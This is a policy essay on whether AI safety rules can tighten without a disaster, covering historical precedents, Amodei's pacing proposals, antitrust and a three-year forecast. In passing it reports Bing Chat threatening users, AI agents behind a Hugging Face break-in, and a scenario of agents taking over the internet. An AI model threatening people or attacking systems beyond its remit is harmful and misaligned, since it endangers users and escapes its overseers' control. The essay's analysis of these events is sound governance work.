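The fastest changes without a disaster tended to meet some of five conditions: people could measure the hazard, they had a remedy, a gatekeeper could enforce the rule, only a few organisations had to act, and some of those organisations stood to gain. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

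Companies can measure some dangerous abilities well enough to act on them. For example, OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra after testing the model's hacking skills. It is harder to measure whether a capable model will behave badly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected models' general capability. The paper also objects that companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

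The scientists who found the ozone hole had no financial stake in CFCs. Anthropic has moved closer to that kind of independent scrutiny by letting METR's evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But it did so voluntarily, and no law requires its competitors to do the same.

Companies have remedies for misuse of current models, namely classifiers, monitoring and better security. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. Nobody has a comparable remedy for a much more capable model that pursues its own goals. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce that danger, which implies that the remedy is not ready.

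The CFCs in refrigerators posed a similar problem around 1980, when DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. By contrast, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

**A gatekeeper.** The European Commission can fine developers, but the United States mostly lacks a gatekeeper. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to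 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, so it may become stronger.

Amodei's proposals of November 30 would create a real gatekeeper. He wants Congress to adopt five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
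- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both their release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead in training or use without matching progress in safety and security.

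The power to block training would go further than anything in the American state laws, and would resemble the British regulator's power to reject an oil platform's safety case. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the federal rules should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to do more, and that obeying them should not shield a company from lawsuits. These are proposals, which Amodei calls an early outline.

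Only a handful of American companies lead the field, and the heads of several rivals quickly welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down. But Parekh reports that Amodei thinks these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A long delay by the Americans alone could therefore use up their lead, though Amodei thinks they have time for reasonable precautions.

The American companies also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration's response was hostile (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to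 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. The plaintiffs built their case from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

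Antitrust law may leave more room for joint safety work than this suggests. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to do it. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a Justice Department letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that limited competition. Another, citing a Supreme Court ruling on engineers, doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition.

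Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement on pace, and probably a smaller one to shared tests or security standards. It is no obstacle to a company that acts alone, as Apple did with certificates. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every company, they would not need an agreement of their own.

Amodei thinks careful companies benefit through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The Straits Times suggests that investor pressure influenced Anthropic's choice of a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends.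 Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. His company's lead is a good reason to check the details of his proposals, but not to reject them. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and its self-interest helped the limits succeed. But the comparison is only partly encouraging, because DuPont had substitutes to sell, whereas an AI company that delays a model has nothing new to sell in its place.

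These conditions look best for protection against misuse. Companies can test for many of the relevant abilities, and they have already shown they can afford the available remedies. The conditions look worse for slowing the development of AI that improves itself, because the remedy is delay. Every month of delay hurts the company that accepts it, and no American authority can impose the same delay on the others. The record gives reason to expect further tightening on misuse and to be doubtful about binding limits on pace.

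### Should anyone count on a disaster?

Some people in the industry think that governments will act only after a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because "that would get governments to regulate". Russell repeated the account in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, adding that the chief executive feared a worse outcome if governments never stepped in. Russell has not named the person, so the remark is hearsay, and it is an AI developer's guess about politics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks a Chernobyl-style catastrophe is only a matter of time, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026).

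Sceptics doubt that such a disaster would change much, because Covid killed millions of people without making governments take the next pandemic seriously. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the public had no obvious company to blame for Covid. Its author expects that governments would nearly have shut down AI research if a large technology company had caused those deaths. The essay's main precedent is Three Mile Island, which it credits with making new American reactors too expensive to build.

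Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than it looks, because reactor licensing had slowed sharply and construction costs had more than doubled before the accident. A clear cause doesn't always bring a quick response either, as the Darien collision and TWA Flight 800 showed. Still, the industry and the NRC did tighten their rules quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the essay's basic expectation is plausible for a disaster with a clear cause.

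Readers of the essay questioned that clarity. One imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blamed on AI and others on terrorists or badly secured weapons, with the argument still unresolved a year later. Another thought small disasters from weak AI systems were more likely than large ones and would produce little regulation. A third thought Congress might ban the wrong things, including some approaches that would have made AI safer. The efficacy requirement that followed thalidomide was a milder example of a rule that did not address the disaster that prompted it.

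The break-in at Hugging Face fits the worry that small disasters may not lead to binding rules. It inconvenienced few people outside the industry, and although OpenAI tightened its own rules, the federal accord that autumn was voluntary. A similar attack on a hospital might have prompted a much stronger response.

The most serious reply is that the first real disaster might be too large to learn from. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forum essayist doubts that an AI able to kill millions would stop there. In the historical cases, every quick response to a disaster came from a government that was still working normally. If the first AI disaster left no such government, the historical lags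 would be irrelevant.

Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Casper and colleagues also show that some calls to wait for better evidence on AI closely resemble what opponents of regulation said about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990.

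Today's sceptics may still be right despite the resemblance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. The DNA guidelines show that a frightening possibility can turn out to be mostly harmless. But these points bear on burdensome restrictions, and Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document, test and report. Those rules are useful whichever side is right, and a legislature can drop them later with little harm.

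Even people who are sure that only a disaster will bring strict laws have a reason to draft them now. After past disasters, governments usually acted fastest when a draft already existed, as with the 1938 drug law. If Congress wrote a law in a hurry, it could copy text from Amodei's outline, the state laws and the companies' frameworks, along with their mistakes.

### A forecast for the next three years

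One could forecast whether, by December 2029, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will all be required to adopt a specific safeguard that is voluntary today, under a rule that an outside party can enforce. The safeguard might be a waiting period before new models work on AI research, or security that can withstand theft by a foreign government. The enforcer could be a regulator, an insurer or a large customer. A duty to publish a framework or report incidents would not count, nor would a rule that had lapsed by December 2029.

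Three reference classes give very different answers.

| Reference class | Reason to compare AI with it | Yearly rate | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of ranking in the random sample of risks | AI is one hazard among thousands competing for attention | 1.8% | 5% |
| Major OSHA standards already in progress | Officials and companies are already discussing specific rules | 8% | 22% |
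| Web certificate lifetimes | Companies can comply largely by changing software | 29% | 64% |

The figure for OSHA comes from GAO's finding that the agency completed about 20 of 58 major standards (34%) within five years of starting work. A constant 8% chance per year gives the same result, since 1 − 0.92⁵ is about 0.34. Over three years, it gives about 22% (1 − 0.92³). That three-year figure is probably too high for OSHA itself, because GAO left out standards the agency never finished and because few rules are ready in their first years.

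The random sample seems too pessimistic a guide for AI, because most of those risks never had a president, several chief executives and two state legislatures working on them at once. Certificates seem too optimistic a guide, because the browser makers could already shut out anyone who disobeyed, and shortening an expiry date is far less of a burden than delaying a model. The OSHA class is the closest match of the three, though no American agency has formally begun to write such a rule for AI.

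Weights of 50% on OSHA, 30% on the random sample and 20% on certificates give a forecast of about 25%. Someone who thinks Washington's hostility to a joint slowdown matters more might put 40% on OSHA, 50% on the random sample and 10% on certificates, which gives about 18%. Putting 50% on OSHA, 10% on the random sample and 40% on certificates gives about 37%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a range of roughly 20 to 40% seems reasonable. All three classes include changes regardless of their cause, so the chance of a substantial tightening without a disaster is somewhat lower.

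Some observations should raise the forecast a good deal:

- The White House gives its accord legal force, with specific safeguards and penalties.
- Congress passes a law with a deadline, since deadlines went with quicker rules both at OSHA and for car safety.
- A second leading company adopts a waiting period, or an insurer or major customer starts to require one.
- The Justice Department quickly approves a joint safety plan.

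An incident that harmed the public, with an undisputed cause, should also raise it.

The forecast should fall if Congress bars states from regulating frontier AI without setting federal safety rules, or if the courts use the antitrust suit to punish companies for discussing safety in public. It should also fall if a Chinese developer catches up, since American companies and officials would find any delay harder to defend. Anthropic's actions will provide an early sign. The company has said it will extend its training delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it starts training on time and explains what it achieved, that would be little evidence either way, but dropping the 14-day wait after the first model would be a bad sign for voluntary limits.

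### Is AI too fast for past lags to apply?

Many scholars who criticise comparisons between AI and nuclear technology point out that AI's development is fast and uncertain, and that AI has many more uses than a nuclear weapon and is harder to detect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and found that many of them do not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. We can still learn from a policy that worked for reactors but would fail for AI, if we can explain why it would fail.

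Faster progress in AI does not affect every lag equally. It does not speed up legislation or regulation, because Congress still has to hold hearings and settle disputes between its two chambers, and agencies still have to defend their rules in court. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, past lags would still be a realistic guide to how long these steps take, but they would be dangerously long. Even a response as quick as the 21 months between the sinking of the *Titanic* and the first SOLAS convention would come too late.

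Companies can move much faster, as OpenAI did in August and September. Compliance may also take less time. Railroads took 12 years to install automatic train control because crews had to fit equipment to trains and tracks, but much of the protection around an AI model is software, which can probably be put in place faster than past compliance times suggest. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the security problems it fixed during its training delay.

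Work on alignment may not speed up in the same way. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord used the history of the atomic bomb to reject plans that leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its tight security, and Ord expects rival AI teams to stay just as close behind, which would leave the leader very little time. A company would then need its safeguards, and the rule requiring them, ready before the model that makes them necessary.
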